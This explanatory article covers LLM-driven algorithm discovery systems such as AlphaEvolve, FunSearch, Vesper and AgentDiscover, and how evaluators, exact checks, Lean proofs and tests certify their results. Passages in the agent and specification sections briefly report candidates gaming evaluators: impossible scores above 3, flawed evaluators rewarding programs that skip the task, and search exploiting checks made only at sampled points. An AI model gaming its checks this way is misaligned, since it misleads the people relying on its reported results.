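# Can automated evaluators certify algorithms found by LLM agents?

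## How a language model and an evaluator search for algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can follow to solve a problem, such as sorting a list or assigning jobs to machines. People have mostly designed algorithms by hand, but since the 1980s computer scientists have also built systems that generate programs, run them and keep the better ones. Since 2023 many such systems have used a language model to write the programs. A language model learns from large amounts of text, including computer code, to continue whatever text it receives. It can write a plausible program in seconds, but the program may be wrong. Researchers therefore pair it with an ordinary program that runs each proposed program and gives it a numerical score.

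The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's data centres. Anyone can check the multiplication method by algebra, but not the value of the scheduling rule, which depends on which jobs arrive next. The same kind of loop produced both results, so how much a high score from it proves depends on the problem.

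A *candidate* is a program that the language model proposes and the system submits for scoring. The *evaluator* is the code that runs a candidate, checks its output and returns a number called the *score*, which the search is designed to raise. The *task* is what the people running the search want done, whether or not the evaluator captures it. The *search procedure* is the rule or agent that determines which earlier candidates to build on and what to try next. A *run* is one independent execution of the whole search from its starting program.

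### Twenty-six circles in a square

The running example is a small geometry problem stated in *OpenEvolve*, Sharma's slides on an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. The task is to place exactly 26 circles, which may differ in size, entirely inside a square of side 1 so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

Write (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the centre of circle i and rᵢ > 0 for its radius. The circle lies inside the square when

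rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ.

Circles i and j do not overlap when the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii:

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ.

An evaluator for this task runs the candidate, which returns a list of centres and radii. The evaluator checks that there are 26 circles with positive radii, that each circle lies within the required region, and that none of the 325 pairs overlaps (touching is allowed). If every check passes, it returns the sum of the radii; otherwise it rejects the candidate.

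A simple packing of 26 circles in a unit square can be worked out by hand. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 fit in a five-by-five grid, and their radii sum to 2.5. The twenty-sixth fits into a gap between four of them with radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.0414, which brings the total to 2.5414. Circles that do not overlap cover an area of at most 1, so the squares of their radii sum to at most 1/π. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.877. No packing can reach that limit, because circles leave gaps, and any score above it must be wrong.

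The best packing known before AlphaEvolve had a sum of 2.634, and Novikov and colleagues reported 2.635. In August 2026, the record listed in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* was 2.635983084918, and it was not marked as proven optimal. It had beaten the previous record in July by less than 0.00001, a margin so small that computer rounding can determine whether a program detects an overlap between two circles.

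### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies an initial program and the evaluation code, usually with a plain-language description of the problem. Comments in the initial program mark the only blocks that the system may rewrite. Novikov and colleagues allow a crude initial program, with single-line functions that return a constant, as long as it is complete. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* asks for working code with room for improvement. For the circle problem, a program that places the circles in a grid would be enough.

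Each cycle begins with a database of earlier programs and their scores. The system draws one program to improve, the parent, and several others as inspiration. It does not always choose the top scorer, because a search that only extended its best program could settle on an arrangement that no small change improves, even though a very different arrangement would beat it. AlphaEvolve's database therefore combines two older ideas from evolutionary computation. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each of several kinds, so that an unusual approach survives even when a more conventional one is stronger. The other idea is to divide the programs into "islands", groups that develop separately and occasionally exchange members.

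The system then assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the language model. It contains the parent's code, the other programs with their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. Users can add equations, advice or whole research papers. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the current version, whose classifier labels 86.2% of test images correctly, an earlier version that managed 79.6%, and an instruction to suggest a new idea for improving the code.

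The language model replies with an edit. In the illustration, the reply starts with a comment that the network is small, then proposes more layers and a different training method. The edit must contain a copy of the lines to remove, followed by the lines that replace them. The system applies the edit to the parent to produce a new candidate. AlphaEvolve originally used two of Google's models together, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many ideas and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

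Next the evaluator runs the candidate and returns its score, or several scores if the user wants to track more than one quality. The system stores the program and its scores in the database, where the program can become a parent in a later cycle. As scored programs accumulate, the examples in later prompts improve, without the model itself having to learn. The program that found the 48-multiplication method was 15 such edits away from a standard starting program.

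To test how much the accumulation adds over asking a good model many times, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program in every prompt. On matrix multiplication, and on a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one, that version ended with much lower scores than the full system for the same amount of computing, averaged over three runs.

Evaluation can take up most of the computing time. AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 hours of it on a single candidate, and most candidates are not good enough to justify that. Candidates can therefore be tested in stages, which Novikov and colleagues call an evaluation cascade. A candidate starts with small, quick tests and moves to a harder stage only if it did well enough in the earlier ones. Suppose a full test takes ten hours and a quick one takes a minute. Testing 1,000 candidates in full would take 10,000 hours.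 If only 50 of them pass the quick test, the total falls to about 517 hours. The drawback is that the quick test will sometimes reject a program that would have done well in the full one. This loses a good idea but adds nothing false to the database. Passing a bad program in the last stage is worse, because the system then stores it as a success and shows it to the model as an example to follow.

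### The score and what people want

Following *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), let E(x) be the score that the evaluator returns for a candidate x, where higher is better. Let V(x) be the value of x to the people who set the task. Every step of the loop depends on E(x) but none computes V(x), so the search raises V only to the extent that V rises with E.

For the circles, E(x) tracks V(x) almost perfectly, because V(x) is the sum of the radii if the packing meets every condition exactly, and a careful evaluator computes nearly that. The gap is inherently wider for the data-centre rule, because E(x) came from a simulator that replayed past workloads, whereas V(x) is the capacity that the rule frees on future workloads. Code cannot measure some qualities that a user may want, such as a program being simple to read. AlphaEvolve lets a separate language model grade such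 qualities and add its grade to the scores, which makes that grade part of E(x).

Someone has to write E, and estimates of how long this takes differ widely. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reports that preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, subject-matter experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints before the system moved towards valid solutions. The estimates probably differ because they cover different tasks. A first evaluator is quick to write when the problem is precisely defined, but finding out what it omits can take much longer, since an unstated requirement tends to surface only when a candidate violates it.

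### FunSearch and three ways to use a program

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) introduced FunSearch. It already had the whole loop, but the language model could change much less of the program than in AlphaEvolve. The user wrote a fixed skeleton, and the model rewrote one short function inside it.

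Their main example was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up, position by position, to multiples of 3. The skeleton, which is the fixed part of the program, starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that does not break this rule. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities. A poor function gives a small but valid collection, because the skeleton enforces the rule at every step. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) uses the same arrangement to study how to divide whole numbers into classes without certain sums inside a class. The solver, the validity check and the evaluator stay fixed, and the search changes a single function that ranks the classes to try first.

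Each FunSearch prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the weaker named "priority_v0" and the stronger "priority_v1", followed by the empty heading of "priority_v2". The language model would then continue the text by writing the next version in what looked like a series of improvements. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran several islands in parallel. Every four hours they emptied the worse half and reseeded each with a good program from a surviving island. Their results took about a million samples from the language model. For n = 8 the search found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size.

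Even when the goal is an object such as a collection of lists or an arrangement of circles, it can help to search for a program that generates it. Georgiev and colleagues compare this method with ordinary local search, which makes a small random change to an object and keeps the change if the object improves. Many good mathematical objects can be described by short code, while many of the mediocre objects on which local search gets stuck cannot. Searching among short programs therefore favours structured objects. But a call to a language model takes far more computation than a small change to an object, so brute force can still do better when scoring takes little computation.

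Their answer was to have the candidate search for an object instead of constructing one directly, as it does in the cap set example. In this search mode, as Georgiev and colleagues call it, the candidate has a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and may examine millions of arrangements after a single slow call to the model. Its score is that of the best object it finds. Each candidate also starts from the best object that earlier candidates found, so programs that make large, rough improvements tend to do well early in a run, and programs that refine details tend to do well later.

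A program written late in the search can get most of its score from the object it inherited, and might score poorly if it started from an empty square. This is harmless in the circle problem because the result is the list of centres and radii, and one can discard the program once the list has passed its checks.

It would be a problem if the program itself were the product. Georgiev and colleagues also used a generalizer mode, in which the candidate must solve the problem for any size n and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. For the circles, that would mean a program that packs 26, 27 or 1,000 of them on request. FunSearch had produced something similar for online bin packing, where a rule must put each arriving item into a container without knowing what comes next. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a rule on problems of one size, then tested it on four standard sets of problems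 of increasing size. On the smallest set, the rule used 5.30% more containers than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for "best fit", a common rule that picks the fullest container with enough space. On the largest set, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%, so the advantage grew on sizes that the search had never used. This is encouraging evidence about the rule, but it differs from a check on a finished packing because no finite set of trials covers every sequence of items.

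AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language, whereas the earlier FunSearch handled 10 to 20 lines of Python. It also needs thousands of samples rather than millions. It can evolve both constructors and search programs. Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructors suit problems with highly symmetric solutions and that search programs suit the rest.

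### Coding agents take over the search

In AlphaEvolve, the language model answers once per cycle and cannot run its own edit, so a trivial bug can use up the attempt. A coding agent is a language model with tools for opening files, running programs and reading error messages, and it can take many such steps before it submits anything. In 2026, several groups put coding agents inside the loop.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that keeps the older method of choosing a parent. Vesper has five islands and a fixed rule that picks a parent from the top fifth by score 70% of the time and from the rest otherwise. The agent then gets its own copy of the code and spends up to an hour editing, testing and repairing it, and the evaluator scores what it submits. A second agent can optionally review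 the candidate for signs of cheating.

Ishibashi and colleagues compared Vesper on the 26 circles with OpenEvolve, whose model answers once per cycle. Both used gpt-5.2-codex and a budget of 40 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenEvolve produced 1,510 candidates per run, while Vesper, with the reviewing agent off, produced only 452. Vesper's best packing summed to 2.636. OpenEvolve's summed to 2.54142, which to five decimals matches the pencil-and-paper grid described above, so its search may well have ended there. These are the best results from two runs of each system, after excluding scores above 3, which no real packing can attain. Vesper's tokens also cost more, at about $391 against $245. When OpenEvolve was allowed to spend as much as Vesper, using the cheaper gpt-5.2, it generated 4,239 candidates but reached only 2.502. The two systems differ in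 more than the agent, so the comparison is evidence for Vesper's design as a whole rather than for any one part of it.

In October 2026, Farahbakhsh and colleagues removed the fixed rule. In AgentDiscover, the coding agent decides which earlier candidates to look at, which directions to drop and when to change strategy. It queries a database of every idea and candidate so far, along with their ancestry. A one-line query can return the best candidate under each idea, which amounts to MAP-Elites, but the agent can also follow some other plan. When it stalls, or when its notes grow too long to keep rereading, it records what it learned and stops, and a fresh agent continues from the same database. A separate server, out of the agent's reach, scores the submissions.

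They made the change because no single strategy is best for every problem, so a designer who fixes one in advance is guessing. The results are favourable so far. On a task that asks for the fastest version of a small program on a simulated processor, AgentDiscover's program took 960 cycles, compared with 1,098 for the best of four rival systems using the same model and budget. On the 26-circle problem, AgentDiscover scored 2.6360 with at most 100 submissions, matching CORAL, another system in which agents direct the search. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also had to correct several evaluators from earlier work that gave high scores to programs that did not do the task.

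The number of candidates has fallen steeply. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, a system that still follows a prescribed loop, needed just 150 samples to find what was then a record packing of the 26 circles. The count is less meaningful for agents, because an agent may write and try many programs for every one it submits. Those trials are part of the search even though the evaluator never receives them.

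### Three questions about a high score

Suppose a run ends with a candidate whose 26 circles score higher than the record. Whatever the search procedure was, three questions remain.

Is the output valid? The circles must satisfy every containment and non-overlap condition exactly, including any that the evaluator's author forgot to code.

Showing that a new packing is better requires a fair comparison with the best earlier packing and with what a simpler method would have found for the same effort. If scores vary between measurements, the improvement must also be too large to be explained by chance.

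A program that must pack any number of circles may fail on inputs the evaluator didn't run, which are almost all of them. This problem barely arises for a packing of 26 circles, because the list of centres and radii is the entire result.

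## Exact checks and formal proofs

Some outputs can be validated by an *exact check*, a computation that settles whether an object has a stated property, with no sampling or rounding error. For example, if someone proposes two factors of a 300-digit number, multiplying them shows whether they are correct, however they were found. An evaluator can give no stronger certification, because nobody has to trust the search that produced the object.

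Novikov and colleagues extend this confidence to AlphaEvolve as a whole. In their introduction they write that automatic evaluation lets the system "avoid any incorrect suggestions" from the language model. A later passage is more cautious, and claims only that evaluation substantially sidesteps the model's hallucinations. The argument behind both versions is that running the code filters out the errors, so whatever survives is correct. Written out, it needs four premises:

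1. The evaluator runs every candidate, and the system keeps only those that pass.
2. The evaluator computes its conditions correctly, so an output that passes really does meet them.
3. Those conditions cover everything that the task requires.
4. The result that people will use is the same output that the evaluator examined.

If all four conditions hold, the conclusion follows, and the model's error rate affects only how long the search takes. The first holds for AlphaEvolve by design, but it guarantees little by itself, since a program can run without error and still print a wrong answer. Whether the other three hold depends on the problem.

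### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The 48-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices satisfies all of them. The ordinary way to multiply two such matrices takes 64 multiplications of one entry by another. Strassen's method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the count for 4 × 4 matrices to 49.

Every method of this kind has the same form. Number the 16 positions in each matrix. The r-th multiplication takes a weighted sum of entries of A, with weights uᵣ(p), and multiplies it by a weighted sum of entries of B, with weights vᵣ(q). Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products, with weights wᵣ(s). After expanding the brackets, the coefficient of the pair aₚb_q in answer entry s is

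Σᵣ uᵣ(p) vᵣ(q) wᵣ(s).

The scheme is correct if this coefficient is 1 whenever aₚb_q belongs in entry s and 0 otherwise. Of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. Mathematicians call a table with three indices a tensor, and a scheme with 48 multiplications is a way to write this tensor as a sum of 48 simple terms.

Strassen's 2 × 2 method is small enough to check partly by hand. Two of its seven products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, and the method adds them to get the top-right entry of the answer. The two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct entry. The 4 × 4 check repeats this kind of calculation for 4,096 coefficients with 48 terms each, a total of 196,608 terms, and an ordinary computer finishes it almost at once.

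The programs that AlphaEvolve evolved search for the weights by gradient descent, which approaches a solution in small numerical steps and usually stops slightly short of it. Before checking the equations, the evaluator therefore rounds every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer, which a computer can store and combine without error. Rounding may ruin a scheme that was almost right, but it cannot make a wrong scheme pass, because the equations have to hold for the rounded weights. Novikov and colleagues also prompted the language model for programs that find near-integer solutions.

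The score was partly random because it combined the smallest number of multiplications that a program reached with the fraction of random starting points from which it got there. A lucky set of starting points could have misdirected the search, but it could not affect whether the 48 terms add up to the tensor. The equations compare coefficients of symbols, so they cover every pair of complex 4 × 4 matrices.

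One consequence follows by arithmetic. The entries of a 4 × 4 matrix can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, provided that the scheme never swaps the order of a product, because AB and BA generally differ for blocks. This scheme never does. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but that they could not be applied to blocks in this way. If a is the number of additions and other cheap operations in the scheme, the total number of operations for n × n matrices satisfies

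T(n) = 48 T(n/4) + a(n/4)².

For large n this grows like (1 + a/32) × n^(log₄ 48). The exponent is about 2.7925, compared with 2.8074 for Strassen's algorithm. Matrices with 4,096 rows allow six levels of splitting, so the number of multiplications is (48/49)⁶ times Strassen's, or about 12% fewer.

AlphaEvolve's version had complex coefficients, a drawback for real matrices because one complex multiplication takes three or four real ones. A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed them in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Rewriting the matrices in other coordinates was already known to turn one valid scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. They found coordinates in which every coefficient is an ordinary fraction, so the scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2. They print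 all 48 terms and attach a short program that checks them, so readers can verify the scheme without trusting the mathematicians or AlphaEvolve.

### What the 48 terms leave open

The exact check does not show that the scheme is fast. The saving in multiplications comes with many more additions, which affect the constant in front of n^(log₄ 48). Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut these additions down and compared the result with Strassen–Winograd, a variant of Strassen's method that needs fewer additions:

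| Scheme for 4 × 4 matrices | Other operations | Exponent | Leading constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 multiplications, Strassen–Winograd | 156 | 2.8074 | 5.73 |
| 48 multiplications, 2025 version | 315 | 2.7925 | 10.84 |
| 48 multiplications, 2026 version | 204 | 2.7925 | 7.38 |
| 47 multiplications, arithmetic modulo 2 only | 170 | 2.7773 | 6.48 |

If both methods keep splitting down to single entries, the 2025 version needs fewer operations than Strassen–Winograd only for matrices with more than about 4 × 10¹⁸ rows. The crossover for the 2026 version is near 24 million rows, and storing one such matrix at eight bytes per entry would take more than four petabytes. Dumas and colleagues also give a variant that first converts the matrices to a different representation. Its constant is 5.67, against 5 for a comparable version of Strassen's method, and the leading terms alone would put the crossover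 at about 4,500 rows. That figure leaves out the work of converting the matrices, which is probably not negligible at that size. Practical programs also stop splitting early, and their running time depends on moving data as well as on arithmetic. The exact result may yet lead to a faster program, but these figures are all operation counts rather than measured times.

An identity that is exact in algebra can still lose accuracy on a computer that rounds every intermediate result. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) compares how fast the guaranteed error bounds grow with matrix size. When the input is measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the growth exponent is 2.772 for Strassen's method, 2.628 for the first rational 48-multiplication scheme and 2.335 for the paper's new variant. When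 the input is measured by its largest entry, Strassen's method has the lowest exponent of the three, at 3.585. On random matrices the new variant was nearly always the most accurate. Both 48-multiplication schemes pass the same exact check, so users can't choose between them on that basis.

An evaluator also cannot establish that a result is new, since its equations would hold equally well for a scheme that had already been published. Novikov and colleagues presented AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices. But in a footnote, Dumas and colleagues point to a similar result that Igor Kaporin had announced in November 2024, six months earlier. They add that Kaporin's scheme cannot be rewritten without complex numbers. Since AlphaEvolve's can, the two schemes must be different. AlphaEvolve's scheme may well be new, but it is doubtful that AlphaEvolve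 was the first to reach 48 multiplications.

Finally, 48 may not be the smallest possible number. Finding a scheme only gives an upper bound on the minimum, so proving that 48 is the minimum would require showing that no scheme with 47 multiplications exists over the complex numbers. The minimum is unknown even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best known method uses 23 multiplications and AlphaEvolve also found 23.

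### Circles that overlap by a rounding error

In the circle problem, the second premise can fail by a tiny amount. Computers usually store a number to about 16 significant digits, and many evaluators allow for the rounding error by accepting violations below a tolerance d. Circles that should touch may then overlap slightly.

The resulting error in the sum is easy to bound. Suppose that no two circles overlap by more than d and that no circle crosses a side of the square by more than d. Shrinking all 26 radii by d, with the centres fixed, brings every circle back inside the square and removes every overlap, because each pair gains 2d of space and needs at most d. This reduces the sum of the radii by 26d. A reported sum S therefore guarantees a valid packing with a sum of at least S − 26d, as long as every radius is larger than d.

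This matters if the repair lowers the score by more than the gap between records. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358, a gap of 0.0018. Its packing would still beat the old record after the repair at any tolerance below about 0.00007. The record that Packomania listed in August 2026 had beaten the previous one by less than 0.00001. At a tolerance of 0.000001, the repair lowers the score by 0.000026, which is more than that improvement. An evaluator with this tolerance could therefore have correctly certified AlphaEvolve's packing in 2025 and accepted a false record a year later.

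There is a way to make the check exact. Every centre and radius that a program prints is a finite decimal, and so a fraction. The non-overlap condition contains a square root, but squaring both sides removes it:

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

The remaining operations are addition and multiplication of fractions, which a computer can do without rounding if it uses integers of unlimited length. The full check takes 325 comparisons for the pairs of circles and 104 for the sides of the square. In good packings many circles touch, and their true coordinates often have no finite decimal form, so it is best to shrink the radii slightly before the check. If the violations are no larger than 10⁻¹⁵, this reduces the sum of the radii by at most 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, too little to affect the twelve decimals listed on Packomania.

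The evaluator can also compute the radii itself. *Evolving local corrections for global constructions in combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) describes this for the simpler problem of packing equal circles. The candidate returns only the centres, and the evaluator computes the largest common radius that fits. This is the smaller of two values, half the smallest distance between two centres and the smallest distance from a centre to a side. Badly placed centres give a small radius, but the circles cannot overlap by more than a rounding error. The same idea works for 26 circles of different sizes, because once the centres are fixed, the conditions on the radii are linear and standard software can find the radii with the largest sum.

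This kind of repair does not work for some mathematical answers, because no finite number of matching digits can prove them correct. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a collection of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Some of its problems ask for an object, such as a set of points with certain distances, and a program can check every required property. Most ask for an exact formula for a number that is known only numerically, such as an integral equal to about 1.77425. The evaluator accepts a formula if it matches a reference value to 20 digits, or to as many as are reliably known.

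Agreement to 20 digits does not prove equality. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744 to about 30 significant digits but is not an integer. Wang and colleagues therefore call a matching formula a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it. They also show the model at most five digits of the target, which makes it harder to tailor a formula to the number. This evidence is strong, but it differs in kind from the evidence for the 48 terms.

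### From tested cases to all cases

The fourth premise fails when people use a result on cases the evaluator never ran. A proof can cover those cases, and Georgiev and colleagues once produced such a proof by using three AI systems in sequence.

Their problem concerns Kakeya sets in finite spaces. For a prime number p, the space consists of points with d coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. A line consists of the p points reached from a starting point by repeatedly taking the same step. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. With p = 5 and d = 3, for instance, the space has 125 points and 31 directions.

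For any one prime, a computer can check a proposed set exactly. But Georgiev and colleagues wanted a recipe that works for infinitely many primes, so they ran AlphaEvolve in its generalizer mode and scored each recipe on many large primes. To cover the untested primes, they gave promising recipes to Deep Think, a Google system for extended reasoning, and asked it for a proof and a formula for the size of the set. When Deep Think produced a formula, they compared its results with the true sizes for several primes.

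In three dimensions, one recipe gives a set of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this comes to 53, and writing out the set confirms that it has 53 points. Such agreement made Deep Think's proof more credible without settling the matter. To be certain, they passed it to AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, which turned it into a *formal proof* in Lean. Lean is a language in which every step of a proof is explicit enough for a small trusted program to check. Someone who accepts that program does not have to trust AlphaEvolve, Deep Think or AlphaProof.

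The chain worked because the proof was long but elementary, and because Lean's library of known mathematics contained everything it needed. It failed in four dimensions, where Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a much more advanced subject, and AlphaProof could not handle it. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, only an estimate with an error term that grows like p^(3/2). Georgiev and colleagues had to check that proof by hand, and they did the same in five dimensions. Checking by hand is standard in mathematics, but it is slower and more fallible than checking with Lean.

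The formal proof makes the three-dimensional result certain, but the improvement is modest. The best earlier bound already had the same first two terms, p³/4 and 7p²/8, and the new construction improves only the later terms. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction turned out to match a published one almost everywhere, although nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper.

Engineers face the same gap when a program rewrites a circuit. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the source code of an arithmetic circuit from Google's TPU, a chip for training and running AI models. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. A circuit that combines two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many to test. Chip designers commonly use equivalence checking instead. A program feeds the same symbolic inputs to the old and new circuits and checks whether any input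 could make their outputs differ. It either finds such an input or proves that there is none.

Novikov and colleagues required the final design to pass "robust verification methods", which they do not name, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. If the verification covered every input, the new circuit can safely replace the old one. But this kind of proof takes the old circuit as the standard, so any fault in the old design would carry over to the new one. It also does not measure how useful the change is. In this case, the tools that later turn the source code into a physical layout had independently made the same saving.

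### A quick check during the search and a slow one at the end

When complete verification is too slow even for the last stage of an evaluation cascade, it can be done after the search, on the final program only. Novikov and colleagues did this when AlphaEvolve optimized low-level code for attention, the central computation in most language models. During the search, the evaluator compared each modified version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster than the original, was correct for all possible inputs.

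In theoretical computer science, Nagda and colleagues (2025) similarly used a faster check to guide the search, then rechecked the best result with a slow one they trusted. Georgiev and colleagues report that Nagda's team used AlphaEvolve to establish new hardness results, which show that even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to compute. One such problem is MAX-k-CUT, where the goal is to divide a network into k groups with as many links as possible between different groups. Such results often depend on a small network with special properties. The obvious way to check that network is to go through every possible division, but a network of 20 points has about 1.1 trillion divisions into four groups.

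With this arrangement, an error in the quick check cannot get into the published result, but it can still waste the search. If the quick check accepts some invalid structures, the search will tend to build on them, because they may well score higher than anything valid. The winner then fails the final check, and the whole run may have to start again.

### Whether the formal statement matches the intention

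The third premise, that the conditions cover everything the task requires, is the one no checking program can guarantee. Bérczi regards the evaluator as the mathematical specification of the experiment, so changing it changes what the experiment means, while changing the candidate changes the search strategy. A perfect check of the wrong conditions will still certify the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they tested only selected points for conditions that had to hold everywhere, such as positivity, and the search sometimes exploited this.

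Lean guarantees that a formal proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or a language model has to write that statement, and it may differ from what they meant. Even a small mistake in a definition can change the meaning of the statement. For example, a Kakeya set must have, for every direction, a starting point from which *all* p steps stay inside the set. If someone wrote "some step" instead of "all p steps", a set with a single point would qualify, since one can start at that point and take no steps. Lean would then accept a valid proof that the smallest Kakeya set under this definition has size 1, but the result would not apply to actual Kakeya sets.

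Some mistakes in a formal statement are caught because they make it impossible to prove. When Lean divides whole numbers, it discards the remainder, so 125/4 becomes 31. If someone typed the size formula above with whole-number division, it would give 52 for p = 5. The set has 53 points, so the claim that its size is at most 52 is false. Attempts to prove it would fail, which would lead people to recheck the statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove, and an automated prover is likely to prove the flawed version sooner than the intended theorem. In the extreme case, the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, so it applies to nothing and any conclusion follows from them.

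The usual remedy is to read the statement and its definitions, which are normally much shorter than the proof, and test them on cases with known answers. For Kakeya sets, the whole space should satisfy the definition and a single point should not. These tests can expose a wrong definition but cannot prove that a definition is right, because Lean cannot compare it with an intended meaning that exists only in people's heads and in ordinary language.

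## Tests and measurements

Most programs must work on far more inputs than anyone can run, and usually nobody has proved that they do. The evaluator can then only apply a *test*, a check on some of the inputs. How strongly a pass supports correctness depends on where those inputs came from and what the evaluator compared.

### What n passed tests establish

Suppose that a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. If the evaluator draws n of those inputs independently at random, the program passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

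p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A program with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the n tests more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 passes, one can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That may still be too high. A function that a data centre calls a billion times a day could fail three million times a day and satisfy the bound.

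The bound assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use. If a sorting program passes on randomly ordered lists but its users mostly have nearly sorted lists, testing it on more random lists will not show how well it works for them. The bound also assumes that the program was not chosen because it passed these particular tests, but a search tries many candidates and keeps one that passes. Fresh tests after the search make the bound valid again, as long as nobody uses the results to pick another candidate.

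### Why no procedure can compare every pair of programs

A proof that the new program agrees with a trusted one on every input would be better than any number of tests, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree on every input. The argument starts with any program P and builds two small programs around it. Program A always returns 0. Program B takes a whole number t, runs P for t steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. A and B agree on every input exactly when P never stops. A procedure that could compare any two programs could therefore also determine whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

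The theorem allows methods that work on a restricted family of programs. One such family is kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which checks whether two kernels are equivalent. Volta requires the number of threads, the array sizes, and every branch and memory address to be fixed before the kernels run. Many machine-learning kernels meet these conditions, so each amounts to a long, fixed list of arithmetic steps. Volta carries out the steps on symbols instead of numbers to get a formula for every output, then decides whether the two kernels' formulas are equal. This last step took less than three minutes on each of the paper's benchmarks.

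Volta also finds errors that depend on timing rather than on the input. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if one thread reads a value that another is about to change, the result depends on which thread acts first. This error, called a data race, may not occur on the test machine but can occur on different hardware. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock under one order of execution, every other order gives the same result.

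### Checking each answer at run time

For some tasks, a system can check every answer a program returns instead of requiring a proof that the program is correct. The classic example is Freivalds' algorithm for matrix products, which Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) explain in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*. Suppose an unproven program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random vector w of n zeros and ones and compares Cw with A(Bw). The two always agree if C is correct, and they agree with probability at most 1/2 if it is wrong.

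If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dw is d × wⱼ plus a sum that does not involve wⱼ. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two possible values of wⱼ can make the entry zero, so each round detects the error with probability at least 1/2. With a fresh random vector each round, a wrong answer passes all k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the ordinary product, so 20 rounds add about 1.5% to the work for matrices with 4,096 rows.

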